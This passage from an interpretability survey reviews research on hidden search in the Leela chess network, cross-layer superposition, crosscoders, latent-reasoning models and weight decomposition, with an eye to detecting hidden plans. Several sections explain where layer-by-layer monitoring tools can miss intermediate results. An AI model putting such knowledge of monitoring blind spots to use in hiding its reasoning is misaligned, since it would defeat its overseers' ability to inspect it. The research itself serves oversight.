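Cruz used puzzles in which Leela was undecided between two first moves, A and B. Leela had to give each move a probability of at least 30%, and each had to lead to a clear reply and a clear third move. The player's first and third moves in the two lines had to land on four different squares, and neither line could depend on a quick mate. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles met these conditions. The corrupted boards had to make both first moves worse.

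Patching the target square of B's first move consistently made Leela more likely to choose A, and patching A's made it more likely to choose B. Patching the target square of B's third move also often made Leela more likely to choose A's first move. Information about a later move in one line therefore affected the choice between the two lines, which clearly goes beyond Jenner and colleagues' result.

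It is still weaker than it may appear, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%. Suppose A and B have equal scores and 50% each, and patching B's third move lowers B's score by 0.5. A then rises to 62%, even if the network treats A exactly as before. Leela could assess each move separately, with some look-ahead for each, and compare them only in the final step that turns scores into probabilities. One way to test whether it compares moves earlier would be to check whether A also gains relative to the other legal moves.

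Separate assessments of this kind meet a minimal version of the definition of search, because they involve at least two alternatives and a choice between them. They don't show that Leela generates new lines during the forward pass, drops bad ones or uses the outcome of one line to decide what to examine next, which a stricter version might require.

Cruz's results on L12H12 fit the idea that Leela assesses each line separately. In the puzzles with two lines, the head carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square within each line, and little information between the lines. It carried some between lines in positions that Cruz constructed by hand, where two first moves both led to mate. But these positions were unusual enough that Leela didn't always find either mate, so they are a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

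The samples are also small, with between 36 and 111 puzzles in each of the four types of two-line puzzle for which Cruz shows results. In about half to two thirds of all the puzzles, Leela had a noticeable preference for one of the moves, which may have reduced the effects. Cruz says he can't determine whether Leela's behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

An unpublished test by Jenner's team gave a result closer to what a search would produce. Jenner told Filan that the team set up a few positions with two first moves that each began a winning attack. Leela's evaluation of the position stayed high when they interfered with one of the moves, but fell by more than the two separate effects combined when they interfered with both. The evaluation should behave this way if a position is as good as its best line, and the sum of the move probabilities can't explain the result,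 because the evaluation is a separate output. However, the team never found a way to run the test on many puzzles, so the evidence is anecdotal.

Together, these results make it likely that Leela sometimes considers more than one line. A more direct test would be to make a losing line look like a winning one, but neither Cruz nor Jenner's team reports doing this.

Evidence of search also wouldn't show that Leela is a mesa-optimizer, which needs an explicit objective. Jenner points out that Leela could search with many chess-specific rules of thumb without representing the objective of winning. He thinks it's quite unlikely that the network contains a general search procedure that one could redirect to a different goal. He also doubts that his team's results could show whether Leela aims to win or pursues another objective that usually coincides with winning.

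## Features computed by several layers together

The experiments on Leela traced parts of its computation to single layers, as with head L12H12. But a network can also divide the computation of one feature among neurons in several layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) call this cross-layer superposition in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. In ordinary superposition, features also share neurons, but the neurons for any one feature all lie in the same layer.

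### Layers as parallel branches

This is possible because each layer adds its result to the residual stream instead of replacing what is there. If g₁ and g₂ stand for what two successive layers add, the stream after both is

h₂ = h₀ + g₁(h₀) + g₂(h₀ + g₁(h₀))

Layer 2 receives layer 1's result as part of its input, which serial reasoning requires. But if layer 2's weights don't use that result, the sum after both layers is h₀ + g₁(h₀) + g₂(h₀), which a single layer with the neurons of both could have produced. Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe two layers as "almost parallel branches" with one extra connection, from the earlier layer to the later one. They think a model with more layers than steps to carry out might quite naturally split a one-step computation this way.

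A shortage of neurons might be another reason that several layers compute features together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that computing new features can take more width than storing them. A layer could therefore run out of neurons while the residual stream still has room for more features, and neurons in other layers could do the rest of the computation.

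### Half a million ANDs and a thousand neurons

A toy network shows what this would look like in an extreme case. It receives 1,000 inputs, each 0 or 1, and only a few are 1 at any time. For each of the 499,500 pairs of inputs, it has to compute their AND, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and so needs 499,500 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a much cheaper one. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and computes

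ReLU(sum of the inputs in its subset − 1)

Each neuron's output is positive only if at least two inputs in its subset are 1. Averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs of a pair gives the AND of that pair.

Suppose there are 1,000 neurons and each reads 100 inputs. About ten neurons then read both inputs in any given pair. If both inputs are 1 and all others are 0, these ten neurons all output 1, so their average is 1. If only one of the two is 1, along with one unrelated input, each of the ten neurons outputs 1 only if it also reads the unrelated input. About one in ten does, so the average is about 0.1 when it should be 0.

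The error grows with the number of active inputs. With one input of the pair and ten unrelated inputs active, the average is about 1, the same as when both inputs of the pair are active. The method therefore works only if few inputs are active at once. Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. However, their proof applies to very large numbers of inputs. In this small example, roughly two dozen of the 499,500 pairs would have no neuron in common.

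Suppose the 1,000 neurons are spread at random over 20 layers, with 50 in each. One part of the residual stream is reserved for the inputs, which every neuron reads, and another for the outputs, which no neuron reads. Each neuron then receives the same input whichever layer it is in, so the final result is the same as if all 1,000 were in a single MLP.

The ten neurons for a typical pair now lie in about eight different layers, and any one layer has no neuron for about 60% of the pairs. A neuron that responds shows only that at least two of its 100 inputs are active, and these could be any of 4,950 pairs. So no single layer computes any of the ANDs cleanly. Halfway through the network, about half of a pair's neurons have added their results, so an average that should reach 1 is only about 0.5.

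The researcher who proposed this example predicts that a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream before the last MLP would mostly find half-computed nonsense. A probe trained on labeled examples of one pair might do better, because even five neurons give a rough estimate of an AND.

The layers in this network work in parallel. No neuron uses another's output, so the 20 layers could be in any order and the result would be the same. In a two-hop question, by contrast, the model fails if the layer that looks up John Lennon's spouse comes before the layer that identifies Lennon. Cross-layer superposition can therefore make a computation hard to locate, but it doesn't add steps to the reasoning. It may leave fewer layers for serial steps, because a step that uses the completed AND must come after the last of the neurons that compute it.

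A network can combine the two. Hänni and colleagues also construct deep networks that carry out many such steps in sequence, with extra layers between steps to correct accumulated errors.

### What a trained network does with the same task

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, tested whether training leads to the solution that Hänni and colleagues constructed. He trained a network with one layer of neurons, followed by a linear readout, to compute the ANDs of 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time. The network usually had 1,000 neurons.

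It learned a different method, in which every neuron reads every input and contributes to every output. Each neuron gives most inputs a small positive weight and the rest a larger negative one, for example 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the others. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups:

- A: both weights are positive
- B1: only the first weight is positive
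- B2: only the second weight is positive
- C: both weights are negative

Writing A, B1, B2 and C for the average output of each group, one can recover the AND as

4 × (A + C − B1 − B2)

Suppose each neuron also adds a constant 0.05 before applying ReLU. If both inputs are 1, group A outputs 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25 and the other groups output 0, which gives 4 × 0.25 = 1. If only the first input is 1, A and B1 both output 0.15 and cancel. If neither is 1, all four groups output 0.05 and also cancel. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons.

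The network spread the computation this widely even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own. When about ten or more in every 100 inputs were active, it began to learn cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs.

If a language model used a method like this, researchers couldn't locate an AND in any small group of neurons. But Newgas trained only one layer, so his results don't show whether training would spread such a computation across several layers.

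### How much trained layers depend on each other

The toy network is one extreme, in which no layer uses the result of another. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how far real language models are from it. For two neighbouring layers, they calculated

δ = g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

δ is the difference between what layer 2 adds when layer 1 has run and what it would add if layer 1 were skipped. In the toy network, δ is exactly zero. Kim and Lim divided the length of δ by the length of layer 2's normal contribution. For larger groups of neighbouring layers, they subtracted the effects of smaller groups, leaving only the effect that requires all the layers together.

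They measured this at several points during training in seven models from three families. The table shows four of the models. For the two Pythia models, "start" means before any training, and for the other two it means the earliest version the developers released.

| Model | Two layers, start | Two layers, end | Six layers, start | Six layers, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
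| Pythia 6.9B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 1.08 |
| Amber 7B | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

These figures rose during training in every model and for every group size from two to six. They can exceed 1 because the parts may partly cancel, so they aren't shares of a layer's contribution.

Kim and Lim also removed the joint effect from the residual stream during a normal run. In all 35 combinations of model and group size, this harmed the model's predictions more than removing a random vector of the same length. Later layers therefore use the joint effect.

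The layers of trained language models clearly don't work only in parallel. The result is weaker evidence of reasoning, because a layer that only corrects or amplifies the previous layer's output also depends on it. Skipping a layer gives the next one an input unlike any it received in training, which may inflate the figures. Some neurons in a layer can use the previous layer's results while others in the same layer share a feature with it.

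### One dictionary for several layers

A sparse autoencoder trained on a single layer can't combine contributions from different layers. Lindsey and colleagues developed the crosscoder for this purpose. It reads the activations aₗ of all the chosen layers and computes a single list of feature activations f:

f = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + E_L a_L + b)

It then reconstructs every layer from that list:

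âₗ = Dₗ f + bₗ

The matrices Eₗ and Dₗ are the encoder and decoder for layer ℓ, and b and bₗ are constants. Training minimizes

loss = Σₗ ‖aₗ − âₗ‖² + Σᵢ fᵢ · (‖D₁,ᵢ‖ + ‖D₂,ᵢ‖ + … + ‖D_L,ᵢ‖)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature i in proportion to its activation fᵢ and to the lengths of the vectors Dₗ,ᵢ that it writes to the layers. Because these lengths are added up layer by layer, a feature that writes to many layers gets no reduction in its penalty, whereas it would in the cross-layer transcoder described earlier.

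In principle, a crosscoder could recover an AND from the toy network. If it received the outputs of all 20 MLPs, its encoder could add up the pair's ten neurons even though they lie in eight different layers. The crosscoder would need 499,500 features to cover every pair.

A crosscoder can also simplify the description of features that stay in the residual stream. Suppose features A and B are present from layer 10 onwards, the MLPs in layers 12 and 13 together compute a feature C from them, and all three are still present after layer 14. Separate autoencoders for layers 10 to 14 would contain 13 features, with A and B appearing five times each and C three times, while an ideal crosscoder would contain only three.

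This second use makes the results harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, although it needed about twice as much computing power to reach a given loss. So the layers share a lot of structure, but they would even if each feature were computed by a single layer, because whatever a layer writes to the residual stream normally stays there.

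In work they describe as preliminary, Lindsey and colleagues found that most of the crosscoder's features were strongest in one layer and weaker in the layers before and after it, often fading gradually. They say this is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but could also happen if one layer produced a feature and the next amplified it. They also found that a feature's direction often changed considerably from layer to layer, so the model doesn't seem to pass features on unchanged.

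### Crosscoder features that depend on one or two layers

A crosscoder feature may also depend on fewer layers than its weights suggest. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four small language models and used two measures of how widely each feature was spread across layers.

The first measure, norm coherence, uses the lengths of the vectors that a feature writes to each layer. The second, functional coherence, uses the feature's activation. The researchers set the crosscoder's input from one layer to zero, measured the relative change Sₗ in the feature's activation, and repeated this for each layer. Then they calculated

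functional coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / (largest of the S values)

If removing one layer changes the activation by 80%, removing another changes it by 40%, and removing any of the others has no effect, the score is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5. The score is 1 for a feature that depends on a single layer and 8 for one that depends equally on all eight layers.

In Pythia 410M, the features wrote to nearly all the layers (average norm coherence above 7), but their activations depended mainly on one or two (average functional coherence about 2). Earlier work used only decoder weights to judge how widely features were spread across layers, so it would have missed this difference.

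Demou and colleagues fault standard crosscoders for two properties, both of which their fmxcoder changes. In a standard crosscoder, the weights for different layers are independent, and the loss doesn't discourage a feature from relying on a single layer.

First, it builds all the encoder weights from three sets of small matrices. The weight that connects dimension j of layer ℓ to feature i is

E(j, i, ℓ) = Tr(Pⱼ Qᵢ Rₗ)

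where Tr adds up the diagonal of the product. Every feature uses the same matrix Rₗ for layer ℓ, so the weights for different layers and features can no longer change independently. The decoder works the same way.

Second, during training, the fmxcoder zeroes each layer's input with 5% probability for each token but still has to reconstruct all eight layers. A feature that reads from only one layer then fails whenever that layer's input is zeroed.

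The two changes together roughly doubled functional coherence, but neither was enough alone. Reconstruction error was about a quarter to a half lower than with standard crosscoders, though in Gemma 2 2B it was still higher than with separate autoencoders.

Demou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each feature represented a concept or only a surface pattern, such as digits or closing brackets, based on the tokens that activated the feature most. They then tested how well the best single feature classified texts, for example by topic or language. The next table shows the results for fmxcoders with both changes. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features, and the F1 scores are averages over six tasks, out of 100.

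| Model | Concept features, standard crosscoder | Concept features, fmxcoder | F1, separate autoencoders | F1, standard crosscoder | F1, fmxcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 160 | 2,045 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 128 | 1,324 | 65.0 | 47.4 | 68.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 399 | 1,195 | 64.6 | 47.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 3,319 | 64.8 | 51.2 | 73.0 |

The fmxcoder is clearly the better dictionary by these measures, though the results come from one training run per model, and Demou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o-mini isn't always reliable at this kind of judgment. Without the random removal of layers, the F1 scores were higher still, between 74 and 82, but functional coherence stayed at about 2.

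These results don't show how often language models compute a feature in several layers, because functional coherence measures which layers of the residual stream the crosscoder relies on. If layer 9 computes a feature and the stream carries it through layer 16, a standard crosscoder can detect it by reading just one of those layers. The fmxcoder has to read several, because any one of them may be missing during training. The feature would score about 1 with the standard crosscoder and perhaps 7 with the fmxcoder, although the language model computed it in layer 9 alone both times.

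A circuit that depends on an intermediate result no single MLP produces would be stronger evidence. To find one, researchers would have to change its parts in different layers, separately and together, and measure the effect on the output.

### Three features for one bishop

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried an intervention of this kind on BT4, a different version of Leela from the one that Jenner and colleagues studied. Like that version, BT4 has 15 layers and played without its search program.

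Lin and colleagues replaced both the MLPs and the attention with sparse features. For the MLPs they used an ordinary transcoder in each layer. For the attention they used Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which replaces a layer's heads with 16,384 simpler units that each write in a single direction. The activation of a unit at square i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention from square i to square j, xⱼ is the activation at square j, and w is a learned vector. Each term in the sum shows how much one square contributes. Only 30 MLP features and 30 attention features are active per square in each layer.

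In the main example, White can give checkmate by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, because White's bishop on d3 also controls h7. The network assigned this move a probability of 28.75%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7.

Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7. They write in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82, 0.84 and 0.97 after adjusting for the network's normalization, compared with 0.17 for random features. Lin and colleagues see this as a form of cross-layer superposition, in which removing any one of the features has little effect because the others have similar effects.

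To test this, they set the attention from h7 to d3 to zero in all three features. The features became much less active at h7, but the probability of the mating move fell only to 23.35%. Lin and colleagues then used steering, which changes the residual stream at a feature's layer to

h̃ = h + α · a · W

Here a is the feature's activation, W is the direction it writes in, and α sets the strength. With α = −1, the feature's contribution disappears. Lin and colleagues used α = −2 on all three features, and the probability fell to 0.7%.

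As with the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, this intervention does more than remove the features. At α = −2, a feature that normally adds 3 units in some direction subtracts 3 instead. The fall to 0.7% shows that these directions can strongly influence the move, but it doesn't show how much the network normally depends on them.

Masking the attention lowered the log odds of the mating move by 0.28, while steering lowered them by 4.05, about 14 times as much. The two interventions aren't exactly comparable because masking removes only what comes from d3, but doubling the strength of a removal would hardly explain a gap this large.

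If the three features are backups for one another, removing all of them should have a large effect. The masking test removed most of the relevant signal from all three, but the effect was modest. There may be further copies of the information that Lin and colleagues didn't identify. Their sparse replacements explain more than 60% of the variance in each layer's output, and the rest could contain such copies. Alternatively, the network may depend less on the bishop's control than a human player would. A better test would use α = −1 on each feature separately, on each pair, and on all three. If they are backups, the combined effect should be much larger than the sum of the separate ones.

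Even if the features are backups, this arrangement would differ from the toy network's, where each layer contributes a fragment that means little on its own. In Leela, each of the three features seems to carry the same interpretable information, so someone who examined only layer 7 could still find it. But they could easily miss the copies in layers 1 and 8, and then not understand why removing the layer 7 feature had so little effect.

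A single feature can matter far more when nothing else supplies the same information. In the same position, one feature in the first layer detects White's pawn on g2. Removing this feature with α = −1 raised the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 90.6%, about as much as taking the pawn off the board did (91.7%). Lin and colleagues think the pawn makes the network overestimate how secure White's position is and therefore prefer a cautious move.

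### Separate pathways for rival moves

Lin and colleagues also used these features to trace how the network arrives at a move. For each candidate move, they selected the features whose removal most changed its probability and connected those that influenced one another into what they call a "reasoning pathway".

One of their examples has the same winning line as the knight puzzle in the previous section (knight to g6, then rook to h4). Features for the rook's attack are active at h4, and attention features in the last layer carry information about the attack to g6. This agrees with Jenner and colleagues' finding, although in their version of the network the connection was in layer 12.

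To test whether competing moves share a pathway, the researchers compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. They divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both sets. This ratio averaged 7.05% over random positions from real games, which corresponds to about 13 shared features out of the 100 for each move.

| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features out of 100, approximately |
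|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| One move clearly preferred | 1.63% | 3 |
| Two moves almost equally likely | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Features chosen at random | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

The pathways also influence each other very little. In positions where the network clearly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features on the same pathway by an average of 67.1%, but features on the other move's pathway by only 1.8%.

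Lin and colleagues conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel. The network's design partly explains the low overlap between the features for different moves. It scores each move from the activations at the squares where the move starts and ends, so two moves between different squares would have few features in common near the output even if the network had compared them earlier.

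The low influence between pathways fits the view that Leela evaluates each line separately and compares them only when it turns the scores into probabilities. But the 1.8% comes from positions where one move was clearly better, which is where comparing lines would be least useful.

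## What inspecting one layer at a time finds and misses

Layer-local tools, such as the logit lens, probes and single-layer sparse autoencoders, read or decompose the activations of one layer without modelling the others. They might miss a search spread over many layers, because no single layer contains all of it.

### Why every step leaves a trace

The ordering rule is a good reason to doubt this. The layers above layer ℓ receive only the residual streams as output by layer ℓ. If a later step uses the result of an earlier one, that result has to be in the streams after every layer in between. For example, if a network identifies Lennon in layer 5 and looks up his spouse in layer 8, the streams must contain some trace of Lennon after layers 5, 6 and 7.

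The network also can't encode the result in a very complicated way, because the next step has to extract it with a few matrix multiplications and one or two simple nonlinear functions. A probe of similar power could probably extract it too, given the right labels and positions. A search should leave more traces than a fact lookup, because the network has to represent several candidates before it can score them.

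The cases in the earlier sections fit this argument. Researchers found intermediate results in the activations: Texas, the partial paths in the tree model, and the running totals of an arithmetic problem. But these are all successes, so they can't show how often such a result goes unnoticed.

In the arithmetic problem given to Opus 4.5, the two intermediate results became decodable at different layers, so a monitor that reads only one layer could easily miss one of them.

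### Spreading out the steps leaves room for fewer

A network could make a result harder to locate by computing it over several layers, as in cross-layer superposition, but this leaves fewer layers for the other steps of a long computation. The limit below comes from simple reasoning about the ordering rule, not from a published result.

Suppose a model has L layers, each step takes up w successive layers, and no step can begin until the previous one has finished. Then

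number of steps ≤ L / w

A model with 80 layers can fit 80 steps if each takes one layer, but only ten if each takes eight. Ten rounds of generating options, scoring them and choosing among them make 30 steps, so each could take at most two layers. Once a step is finished, its complete result is in the residual stream for the next step to use, and a tool could find it there.

Here w is the number of layers from the first contribution to the last, inclusive. In the toy network that computed ANDs, the neurons for a typical pair would span about 17 of the 20 layers, so only one such step fits.

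Steps in a real model could overlap, since it might begin scoring the first candidates while still generating others, or work from a half-finished result if it can tolerate the noise. The limit also applies only to steps that depend on one another. A search that scores a hundred candidates in parallel might need only three steps, and an 80-layer model could spread each step over 26 layers. So the argument counts against a long hidden search much more than against a broad, shallow one.

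An investigator may also be unable to read a trace in the residual stream, or may not recognize it, for several reasons.

### Results in an unfamiliar format

A decoder may fail to find a result either because the layer doesn't contain it or because it is in a format the decoder can't read. For example, the logit lens misses bridge entities that Patchscopes can read.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a case where one can partly tell these apart. Their small model reasons in continuous vectors, where an ordinary model would write tokens. Before answering, it feeds its final activation back in as the next input six times. Each vector starts another forward pass, so later layers can pass results to earlier ones without any text.

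The training method, CODI, teaches one network to solve problems both with written steps and with vectors. It also trains the network to have similar activations just before the answer in both modes.

In the arithmetic task, the model multiplies the first number by the second, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. It then repeats these steps with the result and each further number. For the inputs 4, 9 and 12, the intermediate state is 4 × 9 + 1 = 37. The next step gives 37 × 12 + 1 = 445, which leaves a remainder of 45 when divided by 50, so the answer is 45.

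On two-hop problems like this one, the logit lens gave the correct intermediate state an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 at the six vectors. Liang and Pan also replaced activations with ones from a problem with a different intermediate state but the same last input. The replacement changed the answer at the start of the vector sequence and at the first two vectors, which is good causal evidence that the model used the state.

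With three hops, both intermediate states appeared. With four or more hops, only the last one or two did, even with 31 hops. Giving the model more layers or up to 20 vectors didn't make the others appear.

Liang and Pan think the model mostly didn't compute the earlier states, though it might have computed them in a form that the inspection missed. Many steps in this task erase information. For example, multiplying any whole number by 10 and adding 1 always leaves a remainder of 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41 after division by 50. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and therefore erase information. A long problem usually has such a step near its end, so a model can often predict the answer from the last few inputs and a rough summary of what came before.

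When Liang and Pan divided by a prime number such as 41, no step erased anything. The last intermediate state then became unreadable too, and accuracy dropped sharply. If the model had still been computing every step in an unreadable format, its accuracy should have held up. A second task, which replaced the arithmetic with randomly chosen functions, showed the same pattern. So in these tasks, when a step left no readable trace, the model mostly seems not to have computed it.

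This is less certain for long problems with 50 as the divisor. The tools tested for exact states, so they could have missed a rough summary, such as one recording only whether a state was even.

The readable states also depended on how the model was trained. In the 31-hop problems, they disappeared when Liang and Pan removed both the training on written steps and the objective that matched the two modes, but remained when only the matching objective was removed. Training on final answers alone may do little to keep a model's intermediate results readable.

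### Not knowing what to look for

Liang and Pan knew every correct intermediate state in advance, and Jenner and colleagues knew which future move to look for in Leela, but someone investigating a model for hidden plans would not know in advance what to look for.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B to reason in six continuous vectors, using CODI and a similar method called Coconut. The models solved school math problems and two kinds of logic puzzle.

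Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed the vectors by ending the reasoning early. On the logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no vectors as with six. Earlier work had suggested that such models use the vectors for a breadth-first search on these puzzles, but that search can't explain why they do well if removing the vectors rarely changes the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer directly, with vectors, or with written steps. On the puzzles, vectors improved accuracy over direct answers by at most 0.3 percentage points, so the apparent benefit of the vectors came from the training.

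The models did need their vectors for the math problems. In one problem, someone does three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model has to find the total time. The solution is to calculate 30 and 40, then add them to get 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded the ten most likely tokens from each vector, then worked backwards from the answer to check whether the numbers in a known solution appeared in a possible order. They found a complete solution in up to 65% of correctly answered problems for the model with the lowest rate, and up to 93% for the model with the highest.

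Some of these matches could be accidental, since each vector has ten tokens and there are often several acceptable solutions. Another method reduces this risk and doesn't require a known solution. It involves proposing calculations that a vector might encode, changing the numbers in the prompt, and checking whether the decoded tokens change accordingly. For example, changing three crosswords to four should change the 30 to 40. This method produced a verified solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

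That is encouraging, but only for small models that learned from written solutions. The method relies on decoding vectors as ordinary tokens, so it wouldn't help with an unfamiliar format. A model is also hardest to interpret when it gets the answer wrong, which may be when someone most wants to know what it did.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

An investigator can use a sparse autoencoder without first listing the expected results. But the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the activation exactly, and the part it misses, called the error, might contain the results the investigator is looking for.

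Some researchers suspected that these errors contain unfinished features whose computation is split across layers. They studied how Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, chooses a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The verb has to agree with "girls", so it should be "go" rather than "goes". In an existing map of the relevant features, the errors at the last word seemed to matter a lot until layer 18, where a feature for plural subjects appeared. The researchers guessed that the errors were earlier stages of that feature.

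To test this, the researchers replaced the errors at the last word with their averages in every layer except the last two. The score fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with everything averaged out. They then restored some of the later features to their normal values. If the errors mattered only as stages of the plural feature, restoring that feature should have repaired the damage.

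Restoring it had no effect, but restoring 25 features in layer 18 raised the score to about 0.6, and restoring features in layer 19 as well raised it to about 0.8. Restoring as few as three features per layer in layers 16 to 21 was enough for a full recovery.

So the simplest version of the idea is wrong. The results fit a looser version, in which many features are split across layers, but they also fit a more ordinary explanation. The errors may contain complete features that the autoencoders failed to learn and that later features depend on. Restoring the later features would repair the damage in either case.

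A crosscoder might have settled the question by finding features that build up gradually over the layers where the errors mattered. The researchers tried to train one, but too many of its features never activated. They also trained probes to test whether the errors contain logical combinations of simpler features. At first the probes did better on the errors than on the full residual stream, but this advantage disappeared with a better training method. There is still no good evidence for or against the idea that these errors contain split features.

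### Steps that look ordinary on their own

An investigator may read every layer correctly and still not recognize the algorithm. In Brinkmann's tree model, for example, a sequence of heads finds the path. Someone who saw only one deduction head would see a simple lookup and have little reason to call it path-finding.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders do not explain how a layer's activations arise or what later layers do with them. It also measures how much crosscoders leave unexplained. The measurement relies on the idea that a good explanation of a model should let us prove, without running the model on every example, that it performs well.

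The proof compares the model's real activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, layer by layer:

errorₗ ≤ Kₗ · errorₗ₋₁ + transition errorₗ

Kₗ is the most that layer ℓ can magnify a difference between two inputs. The transition error is the difference between the reconstruction for layer ℓ and what layer ℓ outputs when given the reconstruction from layer ℓ − 1. If Kₗ is 2 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 can grow to about 10 even without any new errors.

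With current crosscoders, the resulting bound for a whole model is too loose to be useful. A loose bound doesn't prove that the explanation is bad, because the proof assumes the worst case at every layer. But the study also found that in a model with 33 million parameters, the strongest crosscoder feature at each MLP neuron supplied on average only 30% of the total input from all features. The neuron's output therefore depends on how several features combine, which a list of active features doesn't describe.

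The researchers then trained a crosscoder with a penalty on such combinations. In the middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder. A better dictionary can simplify the links between features, but someone still has to trace them from layer to layer.

### Backups that hide each other

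Redundancy makes it harder to find important components by removing them, as with the three bishop features in the chess network BT4. If several heads are redundant in the puzzles where Cruz found no important head, he would have to remove them together to see their effect, but Leela's 360 heads form 64,620 pairs and 7.7 million groups of three.

Extra copies don't make a result harder to read, but they make it harder to show that the model uses any particular one.

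### Looking for mechanisms in the weights

Parameter decomposition, a newer approach that splits up a network's weights instead of its activations, might help with both the links and the backups. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarizes the argument that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

An early version described a network as a sum of components, each as large as the whole network, which takes a great deal of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a cheaper method that splits each weight matrix W into very simple matrices called subcomponents:

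W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent measures how strongly its input points in the direction v and writes that amount in the direction u. For example, one might respond to the word "it" and write something that helps predict "is". A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) developed this into a method called VPD in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. For each token, a separate network estimates which subcomponents the model needs. Training reduces the number of subcomponents estimated to be needed, but it also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same after removing the others, wholly or partly, in any combination. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so VPD tests random ones and ones that an optimizer chooses to change the output as much as possible.

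Suppose subcomponents A and B are backups for each other. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so testing them one at a time would make both look unnecessary. VPD has to classify at least one as necessary, because removing both would change the output. But it may still classify the other as unnecessary, and then the investigator would learn that the function matters but not that it has a backup.

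VPD also keeps the original network's structure, which should make it less likely than a cross-layer transcoder to draw two steps as one.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. The model needed an average of 205 per token. In the second layer, they found a pair of subcomponents that makes each token attend to the one just before it. The pair's weights are spread over several heads, and removing its contribution weakened this attention in every head that had it. An analysis of one head at a time could have missed this.

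The decomposition is far from exact. With only the subcomponents that VPD classifies as necessary, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. Some groups of subcomponents also matter together although VPD classifies each of them as unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the optimizer for longer to find damaging combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 optimization steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320.

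Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every such attack, because the optimizer can exploit random noise in otherwise inactive parts of the network, and they can't yet say how much robustness is enough. They still found these attacks important for identifying which parts affect an answer. In their announcement of the method, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), they argue that this casts doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks.

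VPD only partly captures links between layers. It evaluates each subcomponent by its effect on the final output, so it isn't limited to one layer at a time. A component can in principle include weights from several layers, but each subcomponent lies in a single matrix, and Bushnaq and colleagues rarely grouped subcomponents into larger components. They connected them with attribution graphs, which show how strongly one subcomponent influences another but not what function it computes.

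The announcement, *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". A later comparison suggests that VPD itself isn't yet ready for that. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD against their own method, ASPD, on one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model judge four texts that activated a component and one that belonged to another component, and asked it to pick out the odd one. Guessing would score 0.20.

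| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

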